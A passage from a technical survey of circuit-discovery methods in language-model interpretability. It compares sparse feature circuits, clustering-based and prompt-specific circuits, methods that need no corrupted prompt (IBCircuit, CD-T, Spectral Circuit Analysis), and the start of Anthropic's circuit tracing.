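A clustering algorithm then groups predictions with high similarity. Spectral clustering, for example, treats the similarities as the strengths of links in a network and cuts the network where the links are weak. This requires comparing every prediction with every other, or about five billion comparisons for 100,000 predictions.

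### Thousands of circuits from ordinary text

In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024, published at ICLR 2025), Marks, Rager and colleagues turned this idea into a pipeline that produces circuits from raw text with almost no human input. They used Pythia-70M, a very small model with 70 million parameters, and text from The Pile, a large public collection.

The researchers first kept only the predictions that the model got right with confidence. They required a loss below 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the experiment, which means the model gave the correct token a probability above 90% or 74%. They also removed cases in which the same two tokens had already occurred together earlier in the text, because the model predicts these easily by copying and they would otherwise have made up much of the data.

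Next they represented each remaining prediction as a vector, trying parameter gradients, the model's activations, and the estimated effects of its components on the prediction. For most kinds of vector, they ran spectral clustering on 8,192 predictions. For gradients, they used 100,000 predictions and compressed each gradient to 30,000 numbers by random projection. This was too many predictions for spectral clustering, so they used k-means instead, which assigns each example to the nearest of $K$ centres, moves each centre to the average of its examples, and repeats.

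The result was thousands of clusters, and the pipeline then built a circuit for each one. The nodes of these circuits are features, which a sparse autoencoder (a type of sparse dictionary) had learned from the model's activations. The autoencoder rewrites an activation $z$ as

$$z = \sum_i f_i \, v_i + b + \varepsilon$$

where $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i$ is how strongly the feature is active, $b$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the features fail to reproduce. This error accounts for 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations, so Marks and colleagues included it in the circuits as a node that nobody can interpret.

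A cluster of natural sentences comes without corrupted prompts. The pipeline replaces them with zero. The effect of a feature is the change in the metric when that feature is switched off:

$$\text{effect}(f_i) = m(x \mid f_i = 0) - m(x), \qquad m(x) = -\log P(y \mid x)$$

Here $y$ is the token that actually comes next in the text. Suppose the model gives this token a probability of 0.90, which falls to 0.30 when a certain feature is ablated. The effect of that feature is −log 0.30 + log 0.90, or about 1.1. The pipeline estimates these effects with integrated gradients instead of ablating each feature.

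Zero is a more reasonable replacement for a feature than for an attention head, because most features are inactive on most tokens and a value of zero means that the property is absent. But replacing a feature with zero still creates a contrast, and for every behaviour it is the same one, between the feature and its absence. A matched pair cancels what its two prompts share. This comparison cancels nothing, so features that respond to the general type of text can enter the circuit alongside those that perform the interesting step. The metric doesn't specify a competing answer either, so the circuit explains why the model predicted "4" at all, but not why it preferred "4" to "5".

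### Two annotated circuits

Marks and colleagues published all the clusters and circuits in an online viewer, and they annotated the circuits of two clusters in full.

One of these clusters contains sequences that go up by one, like the chapter headings. Its circuit has general features that advance many numbers and letters, and very narrow features that respond to a repeated pattern around one particular token, such as a "3" that earlier followed the word "Chapter". The narrow features pass the "3" on, and later features turn it into "4". Although the filter had removed simple copying from the data, this circuit still includes a copying mechanism as one part of a longer computation.

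In the other cluster, the next word is always the "to" that comes before a verb. The circuit predicts it through two routes. One responds to words that "to" can follow directly, as in "They were excited to". The other responds to the object of a verb, as in "They asked us to". Both routes influence the output in the last layer without fully merging.

Both clusters had looked like a single mechanism until the researchers read the circuits. The circuits revealed something that the example sentences did not, but the result is less favourable to the clustering, which was supposed to group predictions by mechanism.

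Two clusters are a small sample out of thousands, and Marks and colleagues report no faithfulness score for any cluster's circuit. They call evaluating the clusters and circuits an important open problem. Their quantitative tests of feature circuits cover behaviours they chose themselves. One experiment used contrastive pairs to study subject–verb agreement. Feature circuits needed fewer than 100 nodes to account for most of the model's performance, while circuits made of individual neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half.

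A different experiment does test circuits built with zero in place of a corrupted prompt. The researchers trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using data in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. On balanced data, the classifier's output matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and their profession only 61.9%. Its circuit contained 67 features. A person read each one, judged 55 irrelevant to the profession, and switched those off. Agreement with gender fell to 54.0%, close to chance, and accuracy on the profession rose to 88.5%. So a circuit built without pairs can contain the features that matter, at least for a classifier with a clear label. But the improvement depended on someone reading all 67 features.

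### A faithful circuit can mix two tasks

Datasets that people design can also contain more than one mechanism, and the standard test may not reveal it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* demonstrates this by deliberately mixing two unrelated tasks, addition ("10 + 50 =") and entity binding, in which the model has to remember what belongs where. For example, a prompt might put a key in box D and a rose in box C, and the model must name what is in box D. The researchers used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each task in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and a third for a dataset that was half addition and half boxes. Each circuit contained 5% of the model's connections.

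| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each task's circuit is nearly useless on the other task, so the model seems to solve the two tasks differently. Yet the circuit from the mixture does at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit. It largely combines the two separate circuits, with 28% of its connections appearing in both, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither.

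This happens because discovery methods average scores over the dataset. Suppose a connection scores 1.0 on every addition prompt and 0 on every box prompt. Its average is 0.5, far above that of the many connections that score close to zero on both. The methods therefore keep the connections for each task, and the test can't detect the extra ones because connections that a prompt doesn't need usually do little harm.

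The circuit's size probably contributes to the effect. Llama-3.1-8B has roughly a million connections, so a circuit with 5% of them has about 50,000, which may be enough for both mechanisms. The mixture also doesn't need to be balanced. When the researchers mixed indirect-object examples with repeated sequences in GPT-2 small, the mixed circuit matched the dedicated indirect-object circuit once 40% of the examples concerned indirect objects.

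Mixing is common in these experiments but not universal. When the researchers replaced EAP-IG with plain EAP on Llama, the circuit from the mixture of addition and boxes scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding, so it mostly captured addition. Still, a high faithfulness score doesn't show that a dataset involves only one mechanism.

### How much variety one task contains

The practical question is whether prompts that share a task label also share a mechanism. The same researchers wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the difficulty, the wording or the kind of thing mentioned. For indirect objects, one variant adds a third person, and another replaces the names with labels such as "Person X". For entity binding, the prompts have up to eight boxes, and the question can be about any of them.

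Using three models, the researchers found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer to another variant if that variant's own circuit outscored it there by more than random variation in the test set could explain. The margin was typically about six percentage points.

| Task | Pairs of variants | Transfer both ways | Transfer one way | Transfer neither way |
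|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Three quarters of the pairs come from entity binding, so the totals reflect that task more than circuits in general. Repeated sequences show no failures.

One-way transfer, the most common outcome, has at least two possible explanations. The circuit that transfers may contain all of the other circuit and more, or the two may be different mechanisms that overlap. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the circuit found with questions about the last of eight boxes scored 0.93 on those questions and also worked well on questions about the first box. The circuit found with questions about the first box scored 0.27 on questions about the last.

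The seven pairs that fail in both directions are the strongest evidence for separate mechanisms, but some are more convincing than others. In one, the foreign circuit scored 0.92, against 0.98 for the dedicated one. In another, the foreign circuit scored 0.96 and counted as a failure because the dedicated circuit scored 1.08, even though 0.96 is closer to the full model's behaviour. Three pairs lose at least ten points in both directions without this oddity: names against letters in GPT-2 small and in Llama, and the first box against the last in Llama.

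The overlap between circuits adds little evidence about whether their mechanisms differ. Overlap, the share of connections in either circuit that are in both, was typically 0.45 for the seven pairs, 0.55 for pairs that transfer one way and 0.54 for pairs that transfer both ways. Even two circuits found on separate halves of the same variant reached only 0.58. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* also mentions *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), which found that several circuits with little overlap can support the same task. Circuits with different connections therefore don't necessarily use different mechanisms.

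Earlier studies that the paper cites provide independent support for variety within tasks. They found that models do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb, and that entity binding relies on three interacting mechanisms rather than the single circuit reported in previous work. The variety therefore seems real, but counting the pairs that cross a threshold measures it only roughly.

### Grouping prompts before searching for circuits

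The proposed remedy, data-driven circuit discovery, adds a step to the usual procedure by dividing the dataset into groups before averaging any scores. This takes little extra computation because EAP-IG already computes a score for each connection on each prompt.

1. For each prompt, it lists the scores of all connections, between about ten thousand and a million numbers depending on the model.
2. It keeps the smallest set of connections that holds 99% of the total score and records only whether each connection is in that set.
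3. It reduces this list to 20 numbers by principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the prompts differ most.
4. It groups the prompts with k-means and runs ordinary circuit discovery on each group.

This worked very well for mixtures of different tasks. In all three models, every cluster contained prompts from only one task, although the program was never given the task labels. In GPT-2 small, circuits from clusters of indirect-object prompts were faithful on those prompts, but their faithfulness was close to zero on almost all the repeated sequences. The reverse was true of circuits from clusters of repeated sequences. Circuits from random groups of the same sizes showed no such division.

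Results are weaker for variants of a single task, which are the more realistic case. For the seven pairs in which neither circuit transfers, clustering did separate the variants: all of the indirect-object prompts and 87% to 99% of the entity-binding prompts fell into clusters dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random grouping. But this shows only that the prompts have different scores. A stricter test is whether circuits from different clusters explain different prompts. They clearly did for four of the seven pairs, but random grouping also produced a boundary for two, which is a small difference given so few cases. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping.

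Clusters can also follow the wording of a prompt. In Llama, the clusters perfectly separated sums written in symbols from sums written in words. Yet the circuit found on each type of prompt preserved at least 90% of the behaviour on the other type, so the two circuits are interchangeable for most purposes. Different wording activates different connections in the early layers, and the scores may reflect this even if the model adds the numbers in the same way.

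The researchers also supplied the number of clusters, $K$. On variants of one task, an automatic rule typically found ten clusters where there were two or three variants, so they set $K$ to the number of variants they had written. They acknowledge that these results show what clustering can recover when $K$ is right, and that choosing $K$ automatically remains unsolved.

Above all, the method still starts from a dataset for a known task, with a corrupted partner of the same length for every prompt. It can show that a researcher's category is too broad before anyone spends weeks interpreting a circuit. But it can't find a behaviour nobody has collected prompts for, and it doesn't reduce the work of designing the contrast.

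### One circuit for each prompt

A model may process prompts with the same label differently, so one option is to explain each prompt separately instead of grouping them. Wu and Barez call the resulting explanation a query circuit. They search for it among the connections of the original model, whereas attribution graphs, which also start from a single prompt, use a substitute model that is easier to interpret. Using only one prompt avoids the risk of averaging over several mechanisms.

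Averaging also removes noise, which makes it hard to do without. A connection may score highly on one prompt by accident, but it is unlikely to do so on hundreds. In GPT-2 small, a circuit limited to 1,000 connections recovered about 65% of the model's performance when it was found for the whole indirect-object dataset, while circuits of the same size for individual sentences recovered less than 50% on average. On astronomy questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, EAP-IG needed about 100,000 connections, a quarter of those in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, to do better than choosing connections at random.

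Wu and Barez noticed that a circuit found on a paraphrase of a question sometimes worked well on the original even when the question's own circuit did not. They used GPT-4o to write nine paraphrases of each exam question, found a circuit for each of the ten versions, tested all ten circuits on the original question, and kept the best. On MMLU, circuits with 5,000 connections, or 1.3% of the total, reached an average of 0.6 on their bounded faithfulness score. Without the paraphrases, EAP-IG needed 200,000 connections, or 51.7%, to reach the same score.

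The best circuit reproduces much of the model's score on that question, but with ten candidates and a single number to match, one of them may match it by coincidence. To address this, the researchers compared the circuits for one indirect-object sentence with a circuit averaged over 1,000 sentences. Each circuit had 500 connections, and 66 of these appeared in every circuit, far more than chance would produce. This suggests a common core, although the researchers tested only one sentence this way.

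A second check used sentences where GPT-2 small strongly preferred "he" or "she" in line with a stereotype. For each sentence, the researchers switched off gender-related features they had identified with the best circuit, then did the same with the worst one. This reduced the gap in probability between the two words by an average of 0.063 for the best circuits and 0.011 for the worst. The difference was consistent across 32 sentences, so the score does measure something useful. But the original gap was 0.542, so even with the best circuits, switching off the features removed only about 12% of it.

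It is also unclear how specific these circuits are to their prompts. For indirect objects, the "paraphrases" were nine other sentences from the dataset, with different names. If the best circuit for one sentence can come from another, the model probably uses mostly the same mechanism for both, and a good circuit for a group of sentences may explain both.

Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) also argue for prompt-level circuits in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. According to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, they found several circuits for indirect object identification and propose representative circuits as well as prompt-specific ones. One method, which that paper adapted from theirs, takes the circuit of the most central prompt in a cluster as the representative. Representative circuits are a sensible compromise,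 but they bring back the problem of deciding which prompts belong together.

Query circuits also need a contrast. Each question needs a corrupted version, which for the exam questions is the generic replacement question discussed earlier, with the same weaknesses. Each circuit also explains only one answer, so anyone who wants to know how a model answers astronomy questions in general would have to compare hundreds of query circuits and look for what recurs.

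### Whether a cluster is a behaviour

People usually define a behaviour by what the model does, while these methods define it by how the model does it. The two definitions don't always match. Predicting "to" before a verb is one behaviour by its output, but the model uses two mechanisms to do it. Conversely, the copying mechanism in the circuit for number sequences probably also helps to complete repeated names and quotations, which most people would count as separate behaviours.

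Spectral clustering and k-means can't represent the second kind of case, because they put each prediction into exactly one group. A prediction that uses both copying and counting has to join the copying group, the counting group or a group of its own. The number of groups is also a choice, and Marks and colleagues picked the number that gave the most clusters with more than one example. This is a reasonable way to avoid fragments, but it doesn't measure how many behaviours the model has. A basic check would be to repeat the clustering on new text, or with another kind of vector, and keep only the groups that reappear. If a cluster reappears and has a faithful circuit on unseen examples, that would be good evidence that it is a behaviour of the model.

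A behaviour found in data would still lack a name. The pipeline's clusters have only numbers, and the circuits in the online viewer have no labels. Naming them means reading example sentences and features, which is easy to get wrong. When Marks and colleagues asked volunteers to describe individual features, a common mistake was to name the topic of the sentences, such as politics, and overlook a grammatical property, such as plural nouns. The volunteers were machine-learning researchers, so they were better prepared than most people.

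This labour belongs in the cost formula. If $r$ is the cost of reading and naming one circuit, then

$$\text{total cost} = B\,(d + nc + r)$$

Automatic discovery brings $d$ and $c$ close to zero but makes $B$ very large. If a person needed two minutes per feature (an invented figure), a circuit as large as the classifier's, with 67 features, would take more than two hours. A thousand such circuits would take over 2,200 hours, more than a working year. Researchers who specify behaviours in advance also incur $r$, but only for a handful of circuits, and they already know roughly what each one is for.

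### What frequent patterns leave out

The pipeline finds behaviours that a model shows often and with confidence, but the behaviours that matter most to people may be rare and predicted with low confidence. A pattern that accounts for one in 100,000 of the selected predictions would appear about once in the larger sample, so it would probably not form a cluster, which needs at least two members.

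The confidence filter can discard a prediction even when the model's behaviour is certain. If a chat model is certain to refuse a request but equally likely to begin with "I" or "Sorry", each opening has a probability of 50%. The loss is then about 0.69, more than twice the looser limit of 0.3, so the filter discards the prediction. The same applies to most open-ended writing, where many next words are acceptable. The filter also keeps only correct predictions, which removes every mistake, including those that researchers would most like to explain.

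Some of these limits come from the particular experiment. Pythia-70M is not a chat model and doesn't refuse anything. Running the pipeline on a chat model's own replies instead of text from The Pile, with a looser filter and a much larger sample, would give rare behaviours a better chance of forming a cluster. But the unit would still be a single token, and flattery or deception extends over whole replies. A cluster might capture a model writing "Great question" without capturing its tendency to agree with whatever the user believes.

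A researcher could also collect only refusals and let the program divide them into groups. This might reveal, for example, that the model declines questions about poison and questions about elections by different mechanisms, a difference nobody would have thought to test with separate prompt pairs. But the researcher would still have to choose refusal as the behaviour to study, and know how to recognise it, before collecting the data.

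## Finding circuits without a corrupted prompt

EAP and its variants score a component by how much its activation differs between two prompts. Several other methods find circuits from clean prompts alone, so researchers can use them on data that has no matching corrupted prompts. These methods still compare each component with a baseline, and the choice of baseline affects what the circuit contains. Researchers also use prompt pairs to define the metric and test the finished circuit, so a method that scores components without a corrupted prompt may still need one for those steps.

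### Learning which components to keep

IBCircuit, which Bian and colleagues proposed in 2025, trains a mask over the model's components. Each component gets an adjustable value that determines how much of its information passes on to later components. As Seth and colleagues describe the method, gradient descent adjusts these values to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{IB}}$$

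The first term rises when the masked model does worse on the task. The second is an information-bottleneck penalty, which rises with the amount of information the mask lets through. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between the two.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that both weights are 1 and that keeping a certain head adds 0.2 to the penalty. Training keeps the head if removing it would raise the task loss by 0.5, but removes it if the loss would rise by only 0.1. The outcome also depends on the other heads, because training adjusts the whole mask at once. If two heads do the same job, removing one doesn't raise the task loss, so the best mask keeps only the other. EAP misses both heads in such an OR gate, whereas the mask includes one and leaves out its backup.

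This method compares a component with a suppressed version of itself, so it needs no second prompt. As with setting features to zero, though, the circuit still includes components that the model needs merely to process English. Training takes 1,000 passes over the data by default, and memory use grows with the size of the model.

### Tracing contributions forwards and backwards

Contextual decomposition for transformers (CD-T), which Hsu and colleagues published in 2024, splits each activation into two parts instead of replacing it. One part, $r$, is the contribution under study, and the other, $s$, is everything else. The method carries both parts through the model and measures how much of the first part reaches the prediction. For a linear step with weights $W$, this is easy:

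$$W(r + s) = Wr + Ws$$

It is harder when the model multiplies two quantities. Suppose the first quantity is 3, of which 2 is relevant, and the second is 4, of which 3 is relevant. Then

$$(2 + 1)(3 + 1) = 6 + 2 + 3 + 1 = 12$$

The 6 comes only from relevant parts and the 1 only from irrelevant ones. The 5 comes from both, so the method needs a rule for dividing it. Seth and colleagues acknowledge that their implementation approximates this division in gated MLPs, which multiply two signals together.

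CD-T uses only forward passes, without gradients, but it still needs a baseline. Treating the whole activation as relevant implicitly compares it with zero. If only the activation's deviation from an average is treated as relevant, researchers must choose which texts to average over, as they do for mean ablation.

Information flow routes, which Ferrando and Voita proposed in 2024, work backwards from a prediction. Because the residual stream is a sum, the method can measure how much each component contributed to the vector at a given point. It keeps the largest contributors, then does the same for their inputs. It doesn't need a second prompt or an intervention. But a component can contribute a lot to the stream without favouring the right answer over the wrong one, for example by raising the logits of "Mary" and "John" equally.

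### A second run instead of a designed prompt

Language models usually choose each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can lead to a correct answer in one run and a false one in another. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) uses two such runs as its contrastive pair. At a chosen layer and step, the experimenter copies the residual stream at the latest token from one run into the other, then lets the model continue. This tests whether the activation from the correct run corrects the false answer, and whether the one from the false run makes the correct answer false.

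The experiment has two controls. One copies activations from a correct run of a different prompt, to test whether activations from any correct answer would help. The other copies activations from a second incorrect run of the same prompt, to test whether any change would help. The researchers also measure how often the model answers correctly when they rerun the prompt without copying activations.

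Comparing two sampled responses to the same prompt removes the need to write a second prompt, but someone still has to judge which answers are correct. The two runs also still differ in their text, because the model has sampled different responses. Its activations are identical until the responses differ by a token, and any later difference comes from the tokens sampled since. If one response already contains "Ottawa" and the other "Toronto", a patch may simply carry over the name. The method is still attractive for studying a behaviour like refusal, because both responses are to the same request, but it can't be used for a request that the model always refuses.

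Patching can also use two ordinary prompts of the same kind, which is sometimes called clean-to-clean patching. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) did something close to this for addition in Gemma-2-2B. It divided the problems into 64 groups by the number of digits in each operand, from one to eight, and patched connections using samples from the same group. This produced separate scores for each group, covering more than 79,000 connections.

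Sun then compared the groups by how similarly they ranked the connections. At a rank-correlation threshold of 0.6, the groups formed roughly five families. Sums with a longer first number fell into a different family from sums with a longer second number, although the order doesn't affect the result. The model's accuracy also differed between the two orders, in some cases by more than 20%. So without matching any prompts by hand, Sun found a difference that also appears in the model's performance, though this link is a correlation and Sun did choose the groups by hand. Patching between two sums also can't reveal a component that only registers that the task is addition.

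*Weight Patching* (2026) keeps the prompt fixed and compares two models. It argues that for behaviours such as instruction following, changing the instruction may change the task itself, and a single token is weak evidence of whether the model keeps following the instruction. Comparing models avoids changing the task, but it requires a suitable second model that doesn't differ from the first in too many other ways.

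### Gradients that paraphrases have in common

In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) propose Spectral Circuit Analysis, which replaces the corrupted prompt with paraphrases of the clean one. The method looks for what stays the same when only the wording changes, instead of isolating what changes between two prompts. Like the clustering method of Michaud and colleagues, it uses gradients with respect to the model's parameters. It scores each attention head and each of the two weight matrices in every MLP layer.

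**Averaging.** The researchers take 100 examples of a task and write five paraphrases of each. For example $i$ with paraphrases $x_{i,1}, \dots, x_{i,M}$, the average gradient is

$$\bar g_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x_{i,j})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters. Effects of particular wordings should partly cancel in this average, while effects of the task should remain.

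**Decomposition.** The method divides the model into blocks, each containing either the attention heads or the MLP matrices of one layer. Within each block, it applies a singular value decomposition to the 100 average gradients, which finds perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much of the gradients they account for. It keeps the fewest directions that together account for 95% of the gradients' squared length, which Zhang and colleagues call energy.

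**Scoring.** The score of a unit $u$ in block $B$ is the product of two numbers:

$$I(u) = \underbrace{\left\lVert \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\bar g_{i,B}}{\lVert \bar g_{i,B} \rVert} \right\rVert}_{\text{consistency of the block}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\lVert U_B[u] \rVert_F^2}{d_u}}_{\text{share of the unit}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of examples, $\bar g_{i,B}$ is the block's part of the average gradient, $U_B[u]$ contains the unit's entries in the retained directions, and $d_u$ is the unit's number of parameters. The consistency is 1 if the gradients for all examples point the same way, about 0.71 for two gradients at right angles, and 0 for two that point in opposite directions. The share measures how heavily the retained directions involve the unit's parameters. A unit scores highly only if both numbers are high.

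The share counts all retained directions equally, even though the first may account for most of the gradients and the last for very little. The method also doesn't cancel computation that the model does on every prompt, since this stays the same under paraphrase too. Zhang and colleagues found a gradient direction common to all the indirect-object examples, which they attribute partly to large gradients in the early layers.

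### Twelve tasks, two small models

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M with twelve tasks, including indirect objects, subject–verb agreement, capitals and gendered pronouns. They ranked the attention heads, patched the top $K$, and measured how quickly the score moved from one end of the clean–corrupted range to the other as $K$ increased. A better ranking moves the score with fewer heads. The table summarises how they interpreted the resulting curves.

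| Compared with EAP and its variants | GPT-2 Small | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| Similar or better | 9 tasks | 6 tasks |
| Needs more heads for the same effect | gendered pronouns, price comparison, professions | gender bias, gendered pronouns, professions |
| Hard to judge | none | year comparison, price comparison, coloured objects |

On four of the nine tasks in GPT-2 Small, Spectral Circuit Analysis did better than all three versions of EAP within the first ten heads. On the three tasks where it did worse, it needed about 20 to 40 heads for an effect that EAP-IG achieved with 5 to 15. Describing some of the Pythia results as "similar" is also generous, since for one version of subject–verb agreement the method needed about 40 heads and EAP's variants needed about 10.

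The number comparisons on Pythia failed because the test divides by the difference between the clean and corrupted scores, which was so small that even random rankings produced values above 1.5 and below −0.5. So a weak contrast can ruin the evaluation of a method even if it found its circuit without corrupted prompts. The paper's formula for the test also copies clean activations into the corrupted run, while its captions describe the reverse, and the two directions can favour different heads.

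On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, the ten highest-ranked heads were all among the 26 in the published, hand-built circuit. Averaged over three random seeds, 93% of the top ten were in the circuit. The ranking was weaker further down. The first 26 places contained 16 of the published heads, and the next 24 added fewer than two. Average precision, which is higher when the published heads rank earlier, was 0.69, or 0.66 over the three seeds, compared with 0.86 to 0.89 for EAP's variants and about 0.18 for chance.

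The method ranked the name movers, which write "Mary", near the top and higher than EAP-IG did, but it often missed the heads that detect that "John" occurs twice. It may therefore favour components close to the output, and relying on it alone could leave the detection of the repeated name unexplained.

Another open question is whether the paraphrases help. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of paraphrases from 2 to 15, and average precision was highest with 2 (0.677) and lowest with 15 (0.651). The differences are small, but the study did not test a single wording. Simpler scores computed from the same gradients did worse on all twelve tasks in GPT-2 Small, so the decomposition seems to matter, though averaging over paraphrases may not. If one wording were enough, the method would need even less preparation.

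Storage is an obstacle to using the method on larger models. A run on GPT-2 Small takes only 1.5 to 3 minutes, but its 500 gradients, each with about 84 million numbers, take up roughly 80 GB of temporary storage. A model with 8 billion parameters would need about 8 TB. Zhang and colleagues say that billion-parameter models will require modified versions of the method. They describe it as a complement to contrastive pairs rather than a replacement.

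### Equally faithful circuits with different components

Seth and colleagues compared six discovery methods on indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, using 256 examples for discovery and 256 for testing. EAP-GP is a version of EAP-IG that follows an adaptive path between the two prompts instead of a straight line. To compute the patching score, they replaced every activation outside the circuit with its value from the corrupted prompt. For the ablation score, they set those activations to zero. The last column shows how many of 15 heads from the published circuit are among each method's 15 highest-ranked components.

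| Method | Needs pairs for discovery | Patching score | Ablation score | Published heads found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | yes | 1.00 | 0.88 | 9 of 15 |
| EAP-IG | yes | 1.00 | 0.70 | 9 of 15 |
| EAP-GP | yes | 1.00 | 0.22 | 10 of 15 |
| ACDC | yes | 0.21 | 0.04 | 2 of 15 |
| IBCircuit | no | 0.49 | 0.71 | 5 of 15 |
| CD-T | no | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0 of 15 |

ACDC scored low partly because the setup forced its variable-size circuit into a fixed number of components. CD-T's circuit is faithful on both tests but shares no top-ranked heads with the published circuit. This does not necessarily mean that CD-T has found a second mechanism for the task.

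The experiment doesn't support that conclusion. CD-T's top 15 components include all twelve of GPT-2 Small's MLP layers, which leaves only three places for attention heads. Three heads chosen at random would miss all 15 published heads about 72% of the time. Wang and colleagues also left MLP layers out of their search, so a method that ranks MLP layers highly will look wrong by this measure even if those layers matter.

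The overlap also covers only the top 15 components, while the faithfulness tests use the whole circuit. At the same setting, the library keeps 70% of the components in Llama-3.2-1B. If it keeps the same share in GPT-2 Small, CD-T's circuit has about 109 of the 156 heads and MLP layers, and many published heads could be among the 94 circuit components outside the top 15. A direct test would ablate the published heads inside CD-T's circuit. If the faithfulness score stayed high, that would be good evidence for another route to the answer.

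The disagreement shows that a circuit can be faithful without ranking the published heads highly. Neither measure alone shows that a method has found the mechanism.

All four methods that need pairs scored higher on the patching test, which uses corrupted activations, while both methods that need only clean prompts scored higher when everything outside the circuit was set to zero. These results come from one task and one random seed, too few to establish a rule, but the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues showed a similar advantage for methods whose contrast matches the test. A comparison that uses only corrupted activations may therefore underrate methods that work without them.

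Seth and colleagues also report a test without corrupted prompts. They removed the lowest-ranked 30% of attention heads and MLP layers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and measured its accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. The model retained 98.6% of its original accuracy with IBCircuit's ranking, 57.1% with EAP-IG's, and 50.2% with CD-T's. It retained 51.9% when they removed components at random.

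IBCircuit did far better than CD-T here, although CD-T had scored higher on both faithfulness tests. But the model pruned with IBCircuit's ranking predicted ordinary text much worse than the one pruned with EAP-IG's, so it kept its ability to do the task at the expense of other abilities. These figures come from one run, on a different model and task from the faithfulness tests.

### Which uses of the pair remain

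The methods differ in which of the three uses of a pair they remove.

| Method | Scoring components | Defining the metric | Testing the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBCircuit | Removed: compares each component with a suppressed version | Removable: the probability of the right answer is enough | Used in the indirect-object comparison, but not in the pruning test |
| CD-T | Removed: separates one contribution from the rest | Removable: can trace a single answer | Used in the indirect-object comparison, but not in the pruning test |
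| Information flow routes | Removed: compares contributions within one run | Removed: traces the model's own prediction | Not part of the method: needs a separate test |
| Two sampled responses | Kept, but a second run replaces the second prompt | Removed: someone judges whether the answer is correct | Removed: counts correct answers after patching |
| Two prompts of the same kind | Kept, but nobody designs the match | Uses a next-token score | Removed in Sun's study, which compares circuits with accuracy |
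| Spectral Circuit Analysis | Removed: uses gradients from paraphrases | Often kept: names a contrasting answer | Kept: inserts activations from the other half of a pair |

Spectral Circuit Analysis removes the fewest uses of the corrupted prompt, although it claims to need no counterfactual. Its metric for "Ashgabat, the capital of" is the logit of "Turkmenistan" minus the logit of "Bhutan", which is the answer to the corrupted prompt. Discovery doesn't run that prompt, but someone has to supply its answer, and the choice of answer affects the gradients. When the answer is an indirect object, both names are already in the sentence. When the answer is a year, the metric compares all later years with all earlier ones, so it needs no matched answer.

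Writing the paraphrases also takes work. Zhang and colleagues had Claude draft templates and scripts to check them, then inspected every template by hand. A paraphrase must end with the same token as the original, mention the important name as many times, and contain no word that gives away the answer. For the task about professions, they wrote 120 templates and banned all 22 possible answers along with more than 60 related words. Some of these checks apply to the corrupted halves of the prompt pairs, which are used only for evaluation. But someone still has to know what would give the answer away, so the design effort $d$ is lower but not zero.

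A test without contrast can be too easy to pass. In the refusal experiment, Seth and colleagues tested IBCircuit's circuit by the probability it gave to the right answer. If all the prompts are harmful requests, the right answer is always "No", and a circuit that outputs "No" for every prompt would get a perfect score. Adding benign requests would show that such a circuit can't distinguish the two kinds. The benign requests don't have to match the harmful ones word for word, so a test can include a contrast without using pairs.

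*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, notes that the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task". The researchers used two kinds, one that changes the correct symbol and one that changes the correct content. Without a corrupted prompt, the clean prompts and the metric have to define the task. In the question about how a tiger gets its stripes, a method such as IBCircuit is meant to preserve everything the model needs to answer "D", including reading the question, recalling the fact and finding the letter. It therefore keeps the components that recall the fact, whereas prompt pairs with relabelled options miss them. However, the method can't separate these components from the rest.

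One possible remedy is to compare tasks instead of prompts. Zhang and colleagues used their scores to sort the components of GPT-2 Small into those that matter for most of the twelve tasks and those specific to one task or a related group. They classified seven heads as specific to the indirect-object task, and six of them belong to the hand-built circuit. In a follow-up test, keeping only the directions associated with six such components raised the logit difference by 0.67 on the indirect-object task and did not raise it on any other task. In Pythia-160M, the two components they classified as specific to the indirect-object task had almost no effect on it.

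## Circuit tracing and the work it leaves to people

Circuit tracing, which Anthropic published in March 2025, starts from a single prompt. It needs no corrupted version of that prompt, no paraphrases and no dataset for the behaviour. It produces an attribution graph showing which features are active on the prompt and how strongly each one contributes to the others and to the model's output. People still have to read, simplify and test the graph, and the tests often use a second prompt chosen to contrast with the first.

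### From a transcoder to a graph

An attention head or an MLP layer can do many unrelated jobs, so a graph made of them is hard to put into words. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use features as the nodes instead. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a sparse substitute for the model's MLP layers. At each layer $\ell$, the transcoder reads the residual stream $x^\ell$ and computes how active its features are:

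$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}\!\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^\ell\right)$$

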